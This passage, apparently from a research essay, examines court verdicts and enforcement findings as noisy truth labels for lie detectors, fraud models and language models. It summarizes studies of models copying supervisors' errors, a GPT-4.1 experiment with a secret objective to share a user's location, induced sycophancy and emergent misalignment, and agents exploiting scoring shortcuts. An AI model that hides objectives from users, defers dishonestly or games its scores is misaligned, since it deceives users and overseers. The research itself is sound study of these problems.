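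### What the video classifiers learned

Pérez-Rosas and her colleagues trained their classifiers on the words in each clip and on gestures that annotators recorded by hand. They reported accuracies of 60% to 75% for their system, but individual results varied more widely. A decision tree, which sorts clips through a series of yes-or-no questions, scored 75.2% using all the information. A random forest, which combines many such trees, scored 50.4% on the same information, no better than calling every clip deceptive. It scored 76.0%, the best result in the paper, when it used only facial expressions and head movements.

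Other researchers have since reported much higher scores on the same clips. Camara and colleagues list several above 90%, including one of 100% from video alone, though they call that paper's methodology vague. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports 87.8%. *LegalEye* reports 97% on its larger English collection. People detect lies only slightly better than chance, so these systems have either found signals that people miss or learned to detect something other than lying.

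The classifiers could have learned to use the speaker's sex. Mambreyan, in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, counted the Michigan labels and found that 64.5% of the 76 clips of women were lies, compared with 26.7% of the 45 clips of men. Labeling every woman a liar and every man truthful would therefore be correct for 82 of the 121 clips, or 68%. The best classifier in the original paper was correct for 92.

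In *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, Mambreyan and Punskaya tested this by training a classifier to recognize only the speaker's sex, then counting "female" as a prediction of lying and "male" as a prediction of truth. This scored 64.6%, compared with 57.4% for a classifier trained on the truth and lie labels using the same video features. The second classifier was better at ranking lies above truths (69.3% against 59.3%), so it had probably learned something besides sex. But when Mambreyan and Punskaya applied leading techniques to a dataset without this bias, the results were no better than chance.

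This selection bias comes from which trials had usable video and which clips the researchers chose, so it would exist even if every verdict in the dataset were correct.

A classifier may also recognize individual speakers. Camara and colleagues kept 110 of the clips, and one person appears in 21 of them. Pérez-Rosas and her colleagues tested each clip after training on all the others, so the training data often included other clips of the same speaker. If most of a speaker's clips have the same label, a classifier could guess that label by recognizing the speaker's face or way of talking. The clips of exonerated speakers create a similar risk because they came from a campaign's website and probably look different from courtroom footage.

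Language models given only the transcripts have had mixed results. Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026), in *Semantics of Subterfuge*, tested thirteen models on a held-out tenth of the Michigan clips, or about a dozen. Scores ranged from 14% to 85% on a measure that balances missed lies against false alarms. When they repeated the test ten times, holding out a different tenth each time, one model's score fell from 78% to 61% and another's rose from 48% to 63%. A single test on a dozen clips is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model detects lies.

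OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest in the repeated test, at 78%, when it saw four labeled examples before each clip. Without examples it scored 54%. The experimenters chose the examples for their similarity to each clip, so some may have come from the same trial or even the same speaker. That could explain part of the improvement, although GPT-4o may also have learned from the examples what sort of speech to expect.

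If these systems had learned general signs of lying, they should work on other people in other settings. *DecepGPT* averaged only 60% when trained on two other collections of videos and tested on a third. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) found a similar problem with written text. The researchers asked people to argue for a statement and to report what they really believed. They counted an argument as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. Models that did well on some established datasets performed close to chance on this one. These writers had far less at stake than a defendant, so courtroom lies may be easier to detect. But unlike labels based on verdicts, the study's labels separate honesty from accuracy. Language models tended to treat factually correct arguments as honest.

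### A corpus in which the court ruled on the lies

DeCour, a collection of Italian court testimony, avoids the largest inferential leap in the Michigan labels. Fornaciari (2012), in *Deception Detection in Italian Court testimonies*, built it from prosecutions for false testimony and calumny (accusing someone of a crime while knowing that the person is innocent). Each case began with a hearing where someone testified and a transcriber recorded every word. Prosecutors then charged the speaker with lying, and a second court decided whether the charge was true.

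These judgments are unusually suitable as labels because they identify which statements were lies, so nobody has to infer this from the outcome of another charge, and because Italian law requires proof that the speaker intended to deceive the court. The finding therefore concerns honesty as well as accuracy. A fraud verdict against X's director, by contrast, doesn't directly establish whether he testified honestly.

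Fornaciari collected 35 hearings from courts in Bologna, Bolzano, Prato and Trento, with 3,015 utterances by 31 speakers. Annotators used the judgments to label 945 utterances as false, 1,202 as true and 868 as uncertain. The false utterances include statements identified as lies in the judgments and others that followed logically from them. If a man had falsely claimed not to know Mr. Rossi and then asked, "Is Mr. Rossi the person in front of me?", the question also counted as false, because he asked it to mislead the judge.

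The "true" labels have weaker support. A judgment in a false testimony case need not confirm every true statement the witness made. If a witness said he had been married for eight years and the judgment didn't mention it, the annotators labeled the statement true because he had no reason to lie. That is sensible, but it relies on common sense rather than a legal finding.

Applying even a careful court ruling on a lie to a whole transcript produces noisy labels, because annotators who had the judgment in front of them still often disagreed about individual utterances. Three annotators labeled the same 605 utterances using six categories, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.40. Agreement rose to 0.57 when the categories were merged into true, false and uncertain, and to 0.64 with just "false" and "not false".

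Fornaciari was too confident in considering errors in the judgments themselves highly improbable. Fornaciari reasoned that each judgment followed an investigation and that courts acquit when there is reasonable doubt, but the same safeguards apply to other convictions that later turned out to be false. A truthful witness who contradicts a mistaken police theory might be charged with false testimony. Still, a conviction for lying is much better evidence that someone lied than a murder conviction is.

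The classifiers trained on DeCour were only modestly successful. On all 3,015 utterances, the best one averaged 69.9%, while calling every utterance "not false" would score 68.7%. With the uncertain utterances removed, the best average was 69.8%, against 56.0% for calling everything true. Fourteen years later, Samaradiwakara and colleagues' best result on DeCour was 72% on a slightly different measure.

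The classifiers may have learned fairly crude cues. Fornaciari also tried a rule that labelled an utterance true if it began with words such as "yes" or "I remember", false if it began with "no" or "I don't remember", and otherwise guessed. This did better than pure guessing but worse than the trained classifiers. The trained classifiers were also more accurate on short utterances than on long ones, and he suggests that stock phrases helped them.

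Denials are often lies in DeCour because every hearing in it contains lies that a court identified. An honest witness facing the same accusations would also say "no" and "I don't remember". A classifier trained only on liars can't learn to tell their denials from honest ones, so it might treat an innocent person's denial as a lie. Adding hearings where the court found that the witness told the truth would help, but an acquittal on a charge of false testimony usually shows only that the prosecution didn't prove that the witness lied.

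### Accuracy measured against doubtful labels

Comparing many datasets might show how much weak labels matter, and Loconte and colleagues attempted this in October 2026. They found 6,136 models in the 289 reports they reviewed and had suitable results for 3,653, which were trained to detect lies in text. Average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) after adjusting for datasets with unequal numbers of lies and truths. They then estimated how accuracy varied with label quality, holding other features of the research constant.

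| Quality of the labels | Example | Predicted accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and verifiable | People describe an object that the researchers can check | 82.2% (76.3% to 86.7%) |
| Clear but not verifiable | Researchers tell people to lie or be truthful | 87.9% (83.5% to 90.9%) |
| Directly inferred | A judge's decision | 77.0% (69.8% to 82.8%) |
| Indirectly inferred | Other people's impressions | 12.8% (9.0% to 18.3%) |

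The accuracy gap of 5.2 percentage points between verifiable labels and labels such as judges' decisions is consistent with some of the latter being wrong. If a detector is right 82.2% of the time and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels, the measured-accuracy formula gives a score of 77.0% when about 8% of the labels are wrong. That error rate is not far from some estimates of the rate of false convictions for serious crimes.

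But the 8% gap doesn't measure label error, because other differences could also produce it. People on trial may have rehearsed their lies, and a courtroom transcript is messier than an essay written for an experiment. The "directly inferred" group also includes more than court data.

One reason for caution is that the models in the table scored 5.7 points higher on labels that nobody can verify than on verifiable ones, although unverifiable labels should be noisier. Loconte and colleagues suggest that telling people to lie may produce a cleaner contrast between lies and truths. If so, the way researchers collect statements can change accuracy by as much as the supposed label error in court data does. The 12.8% in the last row is far below chance and can't be a realistic estimate of performance. The researchers warn that their analysis could not separate the effect of the labels from the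 effect of the source, because nearly all of those datasets came from online sources.

They also found that models were 4.7 points less accurate on a different dataset than on held-out parts of the dataset they were trained on. Only about 24% of the models had been tested on a different dataset. The Michigan clips appear in 24 of the 289 reports, which means many teams have tuned their methods to the same few speakers.

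A low score against court labels could therefore mean that the detector is poor, that the labels are wrong, or that the lies are hard to spot. High scores are also hard to interpret. *LegalEye* cites an estimate that about 6% of convictions are false. Suppose that half its clips were labeled "deceptive", that 6% of those labels were wrong because of false convictions, and that all the "truthful" labels were right. A perfect lie detector would then score 97%, because it would disagree with the wrong labels. *LegalEye*'s English system scored 97%, so under these assumptions it either is a perfect lie detector or makes some of the same mistakes as the verdicts. Shared mistakes are much more likely, given how easily a classifier can predict these labels from a speaker's sex or identity.

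### Fraud, or being caught

Accounting researchers have trained fraud detectors on SEC enforcement releases for many years. The best-known detector is probably the F-score, which Patricia Dechow, Weili Ge, Chad Larson and Richard Sloan published in 2011. It uses changes in items such as inventory and unpaid customer bills to estimate how much more likely than average a company is to have misstated its accounts.

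Labeling every company without a release as honest is the simplest way to get honest examples, but it would mislabel about two-thirds of fraudulent companies, based on Dyck and colleagues' estimate of undetected fraud.

Delay adds to the problem, because a recent fraud may not have come to light yet. For this reason, when Yang Bao and colleagues trained a newer detector on SEC releases in 2020, they left a gap of about two years between the training and test data. They also had to deal with frauds that lasted several years. If one company's fraud appears in both sets of data, a model can score well by recognizing the company rather than the fraud.

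*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats confirmed frauds as certain and every other case as unknown. An unconfirmed case may be honest, unaudited, or a fraud that an audit missed. The method estimates the share of frauds that go unrecorded while learning to recognize them, and gives unconfirmed cases less weight as evidence of honesty when that share is high.

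Researchers call this approach positive-unlabeled learning. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) shows how to estimate the false alarm rate by subtraction, without any companies known to be honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are fraudulent and a detector flags 120 companies. If it flags 60% of the known frauds, and these are typical of all frauds, it has flagged about 60 fraudulent companies. The other 60 flagged companies must be honest, so the false alarm rate is 60 out of 900, or 6.7%. Counting every company without a confirmed fraud as honest would put the rate at about 10%.

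The calculation needs a good estimate of how common fraud is, which here comes from outside the labels. It also assumes that known frauds are a random sample of all frauds, which Zavitsanos and Paliouras consider usually unrealistic. A clumsy fraud is easier to catch than one that makes a company look healthy, so hidden frauds probably look more like honest companies than the known ones do. If the detector above flags only 30% of all frauds, because it misses most of the hidden ones, then 90 of the 120 flagged companies are honest and the false alarm rate is 10%.

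To deal with this, Zavitsanos and Paliouras give extra weight to hard-to-classify examples. They report strong results on 14 public datasets, with both random and biased samples of labeled cases, and they also apply the method to misstated accounts. But this weighting could backfire with legal labels. An innocent company that settled to avoid a trial would look like an honest company with a "fraud" label, which is the sort of example the method emphasizes. Both papers try to correct for undetected fraud, but neither corrects for findings against innocent companies.

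Uneven enforcement can also distort a detector's ranking of companies. For companies of a given kind,

chance of a fraud label = chance of fraud × chance that a fraud gets caught.

If every fraud is equally likely to be caught, the labels understate how common fraud is, but a model can still rank companies correctly. If the chance of being caught varies, the ranking can be wrong. For example, if 10% of large companies and 14% of smaller ones commit fraud, Dyck and colleagues' detection rates of 47% for large companies and 29% for smaller ones would give a fraud label to about 4.7% of the large companies and 4.1% of the smaller ones. A model that learned this pattern would rank the large companies as riskier.

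An ordinary test would not reveal the mistake, because the test labels also come from the SEC, so the test measures how well a model predicts the SEC's choices. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 companies are fraudulent and that the SEC catches 33. A perfect fraud detector would flag all 100, and the test would count 67 as false alarms. A model that flagged only the 33 would get a perfect score.

Telling the two apart requires labels that don't depend on the SEC's usual choices. Thorough audits of randomly chosen companies would be ideal but expensive. A cheaper, imperfect alternative is to study Arthur Andersen's former clients, which all faced extra scrutiny after the firm collapsed. Researchers could train a detector on enforcement cases from before the collapse and test whether it identifies the frauds that only the new scrutiny exposed.

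### Facts that judges write after deciding

Legal judgment prediction means predicting a court's decision from a description of the case. Researchers often take the description from the "facts" section of the published judgment, because judgments are usually easier to obtain than the parties' original documents. But judges finish writing that section after they know who has won.

If a judge decides that a company's director committed fraud, the facts section of the judgment may state that he "knew the goods had not left the warehouse". A judge who heard the same evidence and found in his favor might write that he "relied on the bookkeeper's records". A classifier can infer the result from either phrase without weighing any evidence. Judges may also describe at length the facts that support their conclusion and leave out others. Machine learning researchers call this kind of problem leakage,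 because the text given to the classifier already reflects the outcome it is supposed to predict.

In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a program on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether governments have violated people's rights. The program predicted the court's decisions with 79% accuracy, and the section on the circumstances of the case was especially useful for prediction. Ideally, the researchers would have used the applications that people sent to the court. They instead used text from the published judgments, which they acknowledged was a crude substitute.

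Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling later reached an average accuracy of 75% with judgments from the same court. When they trained on older cases and tested on newer ones, as a real forecast would require, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. They also reached 65% using only the judges' surnames. The surnames contain no information about what happened to the applicant, but they may reveal the country involved, because a judge from that country normally sits on the case.

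These tests show that a program can predict decisions without understanding the facts, but they don't measure how much the judges' wording reveals about the outcome. The drop on newer cases could also come from changes in the law or in the kinds of cases that reach the court. A more direct test is to use documents written before the decision, such as the summaries that the European court publishes when it notifies a government of a complaint. Few researchers have done so. In 2023, Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on legal judgment prediction and concluded that only about 7% were actually predicting court decisions.

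Even a perfect forecast would show only what the court was going to decide. Leakage adds another problem if a developer trains a model on the facts sections of judgments and uses the outcomes as truth labels. The court's conclusion is then in both the text and the label, so the model could match nearly every label by learning how judges write about people they don't believe.

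## What language models learn from wrong truth labels

The training experiments described here took their labels from mathematics, school subjects, language benchmarks, chess puzzles and people's preferences between chatbot answers, not from legal findings, so they are only indirect evidence about what a model would learn from verdicts. Their advantage over court data is that the researchers knew the right answers and could check whether a model had learned the truth or the labels' mistakes.

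Language models also differ from most of the classifiers trained on trial videos and company accounts because they learn from a large amount of text before they are trained on the labels. That text may have covered X's accounts or the trial, and the model may already contain an estimate of whether X committed fraud. It can therefore fit the labels in more than one way.

### Three rules that fit the same labels

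Suppose a developer collects allegations and labels each one according to what a court found. A model trained on them could learn to report what happened, as far as it can tell. It could learn to predict what a court would find on the evidence. Or it could learn to repeat whatever finding currently stands, which doesn't require looking at the evidence.

If X inflated its revenue and the jury convicted, all of these rules lead to the answer that X committed fraud. They also agree in every other case where the finding is correct. Training only compares the model's answers with the labels, so we can't tell from ordinary data which rule the model has learned.

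When a finding is wrong, the rules a model could learn from the labels give different answers, and the label rewards copying the finding. A model that repeats the official position matches every label. A model that predicts what courts will decide could also match every label, but only if the courts' mistakes are predictable from the evidence, as they might be when a judge habitually trusts police witnesses.

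*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes the general point with a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. One AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, so it has to work out whether a thief has taken the diamond or tampered with the camera. A second component, the reporter, answers questions about what is happening in the vault. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to label with confidence.

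The reporter could become a "direct translator", which turns the predictor's internal information into plain answers, or a "human simulator", which gives the answers a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in training. If a thief later tampers with the camera skillfully, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. A jury that sees only forged accounts is in much the same position as the person watching the video. Because courts publish their findings, a reporter trained on legal labels could also take the shortcut of repeating the official position.

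Christiano and colleagues point out that a single human mistake in the labels is enough to favor the simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake and the translator doesn't. They suggest that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 training examples, the error rate must be well below one in 10,000. At the estimated 4.1% false conviction rate for death sentences, a dataset of that size would contain about 410 false labels.

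Even with perfect labels, both reporters would fit the data equally well, and the outcome would depend on which one is easier to learn. The 2021 report therefore treats wrong labels as the lesser problem. It suggests several ways to reduce them, such as penalizing an answer only if a person is confident that another answer is better, or having a second AI point out how the person might be mistaken.

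Changing the reward so that it favors honesty has also been hard. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. In the counterexample, a reporter gives varied answers without being more honest, by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video.

This research considers the worst case, so a training method fails if anyone can describe a plausible model that would defeat it. The arguments therefore show only that a model could learn to copy its supervisor.

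### Strong models with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much copying happens in practice. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

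If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student reaches 75% but would have reached 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and the performance of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, strong models trained by weaker ones usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Strong models therefore don't simply reproduce their supervisor's mistakes, since doing so would recover none of it.

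Student models do copy some of their supervisors' errors, though. A student that always gave the right answer would agree with a 70% accurate supervisor 70% of the time, but the real students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. Many students also got better early in training and then worse as they began to fit the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging, but the supervisors were weaker language models, and courts make different errors.

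What the models learned depended heavily on the type of error in their labels. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues built a simple student model that could reproduce every prediction its supervisor made, and it was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they flipped the labels on the longest questions, and the models quickly learned that pattern.

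In the experiment that is probably most relevant to verdicts, the researchers made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor thought the proposed answer was correct. Students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without the added sentence. Legal data can have the same defect, because a judgment's account of the facts often gives away the result, and a model may have memorized the verdict in a well-known case from news coverage.

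Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was largest, this raised the recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it raised the share to only about 5% when the question included the supervisor's opinion.

This method relies on the student model already being able to answer correctly. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also argues that developers need to find out whether the strong model can already do so. GPT-4 had learned plenty of science before anyone gave it bad labels on science questions. But its information about X's invoices probably comes from reports of the case, and if those reports repeat a false verdict, training the model to favor its own answers will reinforce the mistake.

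More labeled data may not help. Burns and colleagues expect a student model with unlimited labels to imitate its teacher perfectly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually removed the student's advantage over the teacher, even when the student was far more capable.

### Which errors a student inherits

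Recent theory helps to explain these results. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn in a simple, linear way. They split the supervisor's average squared error into a part that the student can represent, E₁, and a part that it can't, E₂. In the main case they analyze, the supervisor's error is E₁ + E₂, while the student's is

A + E₁,

where A is the error the student would have made with perfect labels. The student inherits E₁ in full and filters out E₂.

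Equally accurate supervisors can therefore have very different effects on the student. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two hypothetical scenarios, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In court labels, a clerk's typing mistakes are probably close to E₂, because nothing in the case predicts them. A judge's habit of believing the police belongs in E₁ if the model can see which witnesses were police officers.

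Li and Cai also prove that developers can't always tell from unlabeled data which supervisor to trust. They construct two worlds in which each supervisor gives the same answers in both, but the best choice of supervisor differs, so only correct labels can distinguish the worlds. The number of correct labels needed depends partly on how many sources of labels the developer is comparing, not on how complex the student is. A fairly small set of cases with independently verified facts could therefore be valuable, although the proof doesn't cover the nonlinear fine-tuning that developers normally use.

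A related analysis, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), distinguishes between errors a student model learns from noisy labels and errors it learns from misleading patterns, such as one group of people appearing more often in the training data than in the test data. The Michigan trial clips contain a misleading pattern of this kind, since deception labels were much more common for women than for men.

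Some newer methods try to identify the bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor that uses the weak teacher's internal activity to estimate whether each of its labels is right. This method can't be used on jury verdicts, because it needs access to the internal activity of whatever produced the labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents research how to train a strong model on a weak model's chat-preference labels. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents recovered 97% within five days.

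One of the agents' successful methods estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's own predictions. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. That poor transfer makes the method less attractive for cleaning up verdicts.

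The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on the true labels, which a dataset builder with only verdicts could not do. Some used these scores to find shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often the right one. If the scores had been based on court findings, the same search would have favored methods that predict what courts decide.

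### Random errors and consistent ones

The student models in these experiments had learned from ordinary text before training on any wrong labels. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, instead trained models from scratch on contradictory text. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Some models were trained on random errors, and others on errors from a single false rule applied to every problem of the same type.

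Krestnikov measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P(all possible wrong solutions)].

A model that merely reproduced how often it had seen each solution would score 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | Share for correct solution, random errors | Share for correct solution, consistent false rule |
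|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models gave the correct solution a modest advantage over random errors, but none gave it an advantage over the consistent rule. The smaller models scored low because they spread a lot of probability over wrong solutions that had never appeared in the text, not because they favored errors. The consistent false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable, and correcting for length brings the last column to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

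Measuring against all the possible errors matters because the usual test compares the correct solution with only one. A model trained on ten kinds of error may split its probability among them, making the correct solution more probable than any single error even if the model has no preference for truth. On the usual test, the 86-million-parameter model chose correctly 87.4% of the time.

Krestnikov originally proposed that models prefer truth because it takes less information to describe than a complicated error. Two experiments designed to support this became negative controls. In one, increasing the number of false rules from one to ten raised accuracy on the usual test from 47% to 90%, but the share for the correct solution fell from 48% to 39%. In the other, a single false rule used an increasingly long table of numbers. The correct solution did better against the one error in the text,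 but not against all the errors the rule could have produced. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that models filter out errors more strongly when the errors take more information to describe.

One simple rule was an exception to the result for consistent rules. It altered only the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution scored 55.6% against this rule in the 86-million-parameter model and 62.6% in the smallest model. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model filters out an error, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

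A further experiment, with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, suggests that it matters whether errors are predictable. The correct solution's share was 54% to 57% when errors were unpredictable, but only 43% to 45% when one visible digit was enough to predict the wrong answer in the text. Even then, the correct solution was more probable than that wrong answer, so the lower share may reflect lost confidence rather than a preference for the false system.

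The experiment also gave the true and false sides equal space, but after a false conviction, the articles and databases that repeat the verdict probably outnumber those that dispute it. In a separate test, models preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed it, and in 90% when 80% did.

These models were tiny by current standards, and most of the results concern arithmetic and algebra, but Krestnikov also found that models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs failed to filter out a consistent substitution, such as replacing every "France" with "Japan". The results suggest that a model would be less able to filter out a shared mistake, such as the one behind the Post Office convictions, than scattered errors by juries.

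### Correct labels that the model doesn't believe

The evidence so far concerns accuracy. The best evidence on how labels affect honesty comes from *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), a study that trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes. The researchers wrote 385 high-school-level questions in 12 subjects and used each one twice, making 770 examples. The model answered correctly in half of the examples and falsely in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to produce both the answers and the replies.

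They then tested the model in a very different setting. In four long tasks, it worked for a user while following an instruction it was told to keep secret. In one, it planned a day trip while indefinitely sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterward, the researchers asked the model about its objectives.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to admit small factual errors also led it to admit something much more serious, that it had a secret objective. The original model never admitted to one. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it rarely confessed to one that it didn't have. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98, while the original's was 0. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

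Li and colleagues then asked whether the admissions had to match the facts or the model's beliefs. The two usually coincide, so the researchers looked for hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They took this as a sign that the model believed the wrong answer.

They made two versions of the training data from these questions. In the version that matched the facts, the model learned to call its usual wrong answer false and the correct answer true. This largely removed the effect on honesty about hidden objectives. In the other version, the model learned the opposite. These labels were factually wrong but matched what the model believed, and they restored much, but not all, of the effect.

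The likely explanation is that the labels matching the facts trained the model to lie, in the sense that it learned to give answers it didn't believe.

If this carries over to legal labels, even a correct verdict can make a model less honest, because rewarding the model for repeating a verdict it disbelieves may teach it to give the expected answer instead of its own. Training on a false conviction that the model believes would harm its honesty less but make it less accurate. If a developer removed every false verdict from the dataset, it would still contain true verdicts that the model doubts.

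That is a large conclusion to draw from one experiment. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a single model and tested its honesty about instructions in its prompt, not about events in the world. Confessing also meant disobeying the instruction to keep the objective secret, and the fine-tuned model was less obedient in general. It followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 61% of the time, down from 72% before fine-tuning. The researchers think the drop in obedience probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause.

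Repeated wrong answers are also an imperfect measure of what a model believes, especially on questions this hard. And a model might come to believe correct verdicts during training. The experiment gave the model only statements about which answers were true, whereas a judge's written reasons might persuade it.

### Side effects of training on false statements

Training on falsehoods can also change how a model behaves beyond the subject it was trained on. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give some false answers but left out the admissions, its accuracy at judging whether its own answers were true fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The full training, with the admissions, did not significantly reduce the model's performance on three difficult science and mathematics benchmarks, as long as it reasoned step by step.

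Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately created models with several kinds of bad behavior. One was emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as risky financial advice, showed harmful tendencies on other subjects too.

A few false verdicts are unlikely to have such a strong effect, because bad financial advice is often recognizably bad, while a false verdict looks like a true one unless the model has already learned something about the case. The risk would be greater with convictions that are widely known to be false, because the model would be trained to state what it has already learned is untrue.

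Training on court findings more closely resembles their method for creating sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The training data contained only users who had correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so every label was right, and the model learned to confirm their answers. The researchers then gave it users with wrong answers and counted how often it confirmed those too. The training data fit both checking the arithmetic and agreeing with the user, but only a model that had learned to check would correct the wrong answers. Similarly, a dataset containing only correct verdicts could teach a model to agree with courts.

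Africa and Mani left out the runs in which the model failed to pick up the bad behavior, so their results are evidence that correct labels can teach a model to agree, but they don't show how often this happens.

They also tested seven kinds of consistency training, which rewards a model for agreeing with itself across different samples or wordings. This training can be tried as a remedy for bad labels without first finding them. It generally reduced emergent misalignment but tended to make sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of the runs on sycophantic models reduced sycophancy. Their explanation is that consistency training weakens unstable behavior and strengthens stable behavior, whether or not it is desirable. A settled habit of deferring to courts would probably be stable, so consistency training would probably strengthen it.

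### A test that would separate the three rules

To find out what a model has learned from verdicts, researchers need cases where the verdict was wrong and they know the facts from another source. The best candidate for that source is DNA evidence obtained after the trial. Christiano and colleagues discuss using situations where an honest reporter and a human simulator would give different answers, and recommend keeping those situations out of the training data.

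Researchers could first fine-tune a model on convictions that later DNA tests supported. All the labels would be correct, and any of the three rules would fit them. Next, they would give the model new cases, each with a summary of the trial evidence, the later DNA result and the current status of the conviction, and ask whether the person committed the crime. The table shows each rule's answers for cases in which the trial court convicted without seeing the DNA result.

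| Later DNA evidence and status of the conviction | Report what happened | Predict the trial court's finding | Repeat the official position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports guilt; conviction stands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Points to innocence; conviction stands | No | Yes | Yes |
| Points to innocence; conviction quashed | No | Yes | No |
| Supports guilt; conviction quashed on procedural grounds | Yes | Yes | No |

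No two columns are the same, so a model's pattern of answers would indicate which rule it was following. However, a model might predict what a court would decide today, given the DNA result. It would then usually answer "no" in the second row and appear to be reporting the facts. The researchers could check for this by adding cases in which a judge would have to exclude the DNA result, for example because the police took the sample unlawfully. The exclusion would change the court's finding but not who committed the crime.

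They would also need to find out what the model believed by asking it neutral questions about each case before and after the fine-tuning. Otherwise they could not tell whether a wrong "yes" was an honest mistake or a sign that the training had made the model less honest.

A second round could gradually raise the share of false convictions in the training data from zero to about 12%, close to the estimated error rate in the old Virginia cases. If Christiano and colleagues are right, the model should move toward predicting what courts would find or repeating the official position as the share grows. Comparing randomly scattered false convictions with ones that share a cause, such as the same unreliable forensic method, would test whether Krestnikov's results apply to legal labels.

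Finding enough cases would be difficult. The Virginia project produced only 29 in which DNA and the case file pointed to innocence. With 29 test cases, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. That many cases could distinguish a model that nearly always follows the verdict from one that nearly always follows the DNA, but could not reveal a slight tendency toward either. Researchers could add famous exonerations, but these were probably in the model's training data, so researchers would have to change the names and details and check that the model could no longer identify the cases.

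The cases would also be mostly rapes and murders, because those are the crimes that leave DNA. A model that gave accurate answers about these cases might still repeat the official position on accounting fraud, which seldom leaves a physical sample to test.

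## Ways to use a legal finding without labelling it true

A dataset builder who doesn't trust legal findings enough to copy them as truth labels can still use them in other ways. In an invented case, a jury convicts a man called Cole in March 2019 of burgling a warehouse, mostly because a guard picked him out of a lineup. Cole was at home on the night of the burglary. In 2024 a laboratory matches DNA in blood from the broken window to another man, and an appeal court quashes the conviction.

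The table compares the plain truth label with four alternatives for a dataset built in June 2020. The 95% figure is invented.

| Use of the finding | What the builder records in 2020 | After the appeal in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain truth label | "Cole burgled the warehouse" is true | The label was always wrong |
| Attribution | "A jury convicted Cole of burglary in March 2019, and the conviction stood in June 2020" is true | The statement is still true, but needs an update about the appeal |
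| Probability label | "Cole burgled the warehouse" is 95% likely | The builder needs a much lower number |
| Statistical correction | "Cole burgled the warehouse" is true, but training allows for an estimated rate of error | The builder should change or remove the label |
| Physical evidence only | Nothing, because the case rests on one witness | The DNA supports a label about whose blood was on the glass |

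### Attribution

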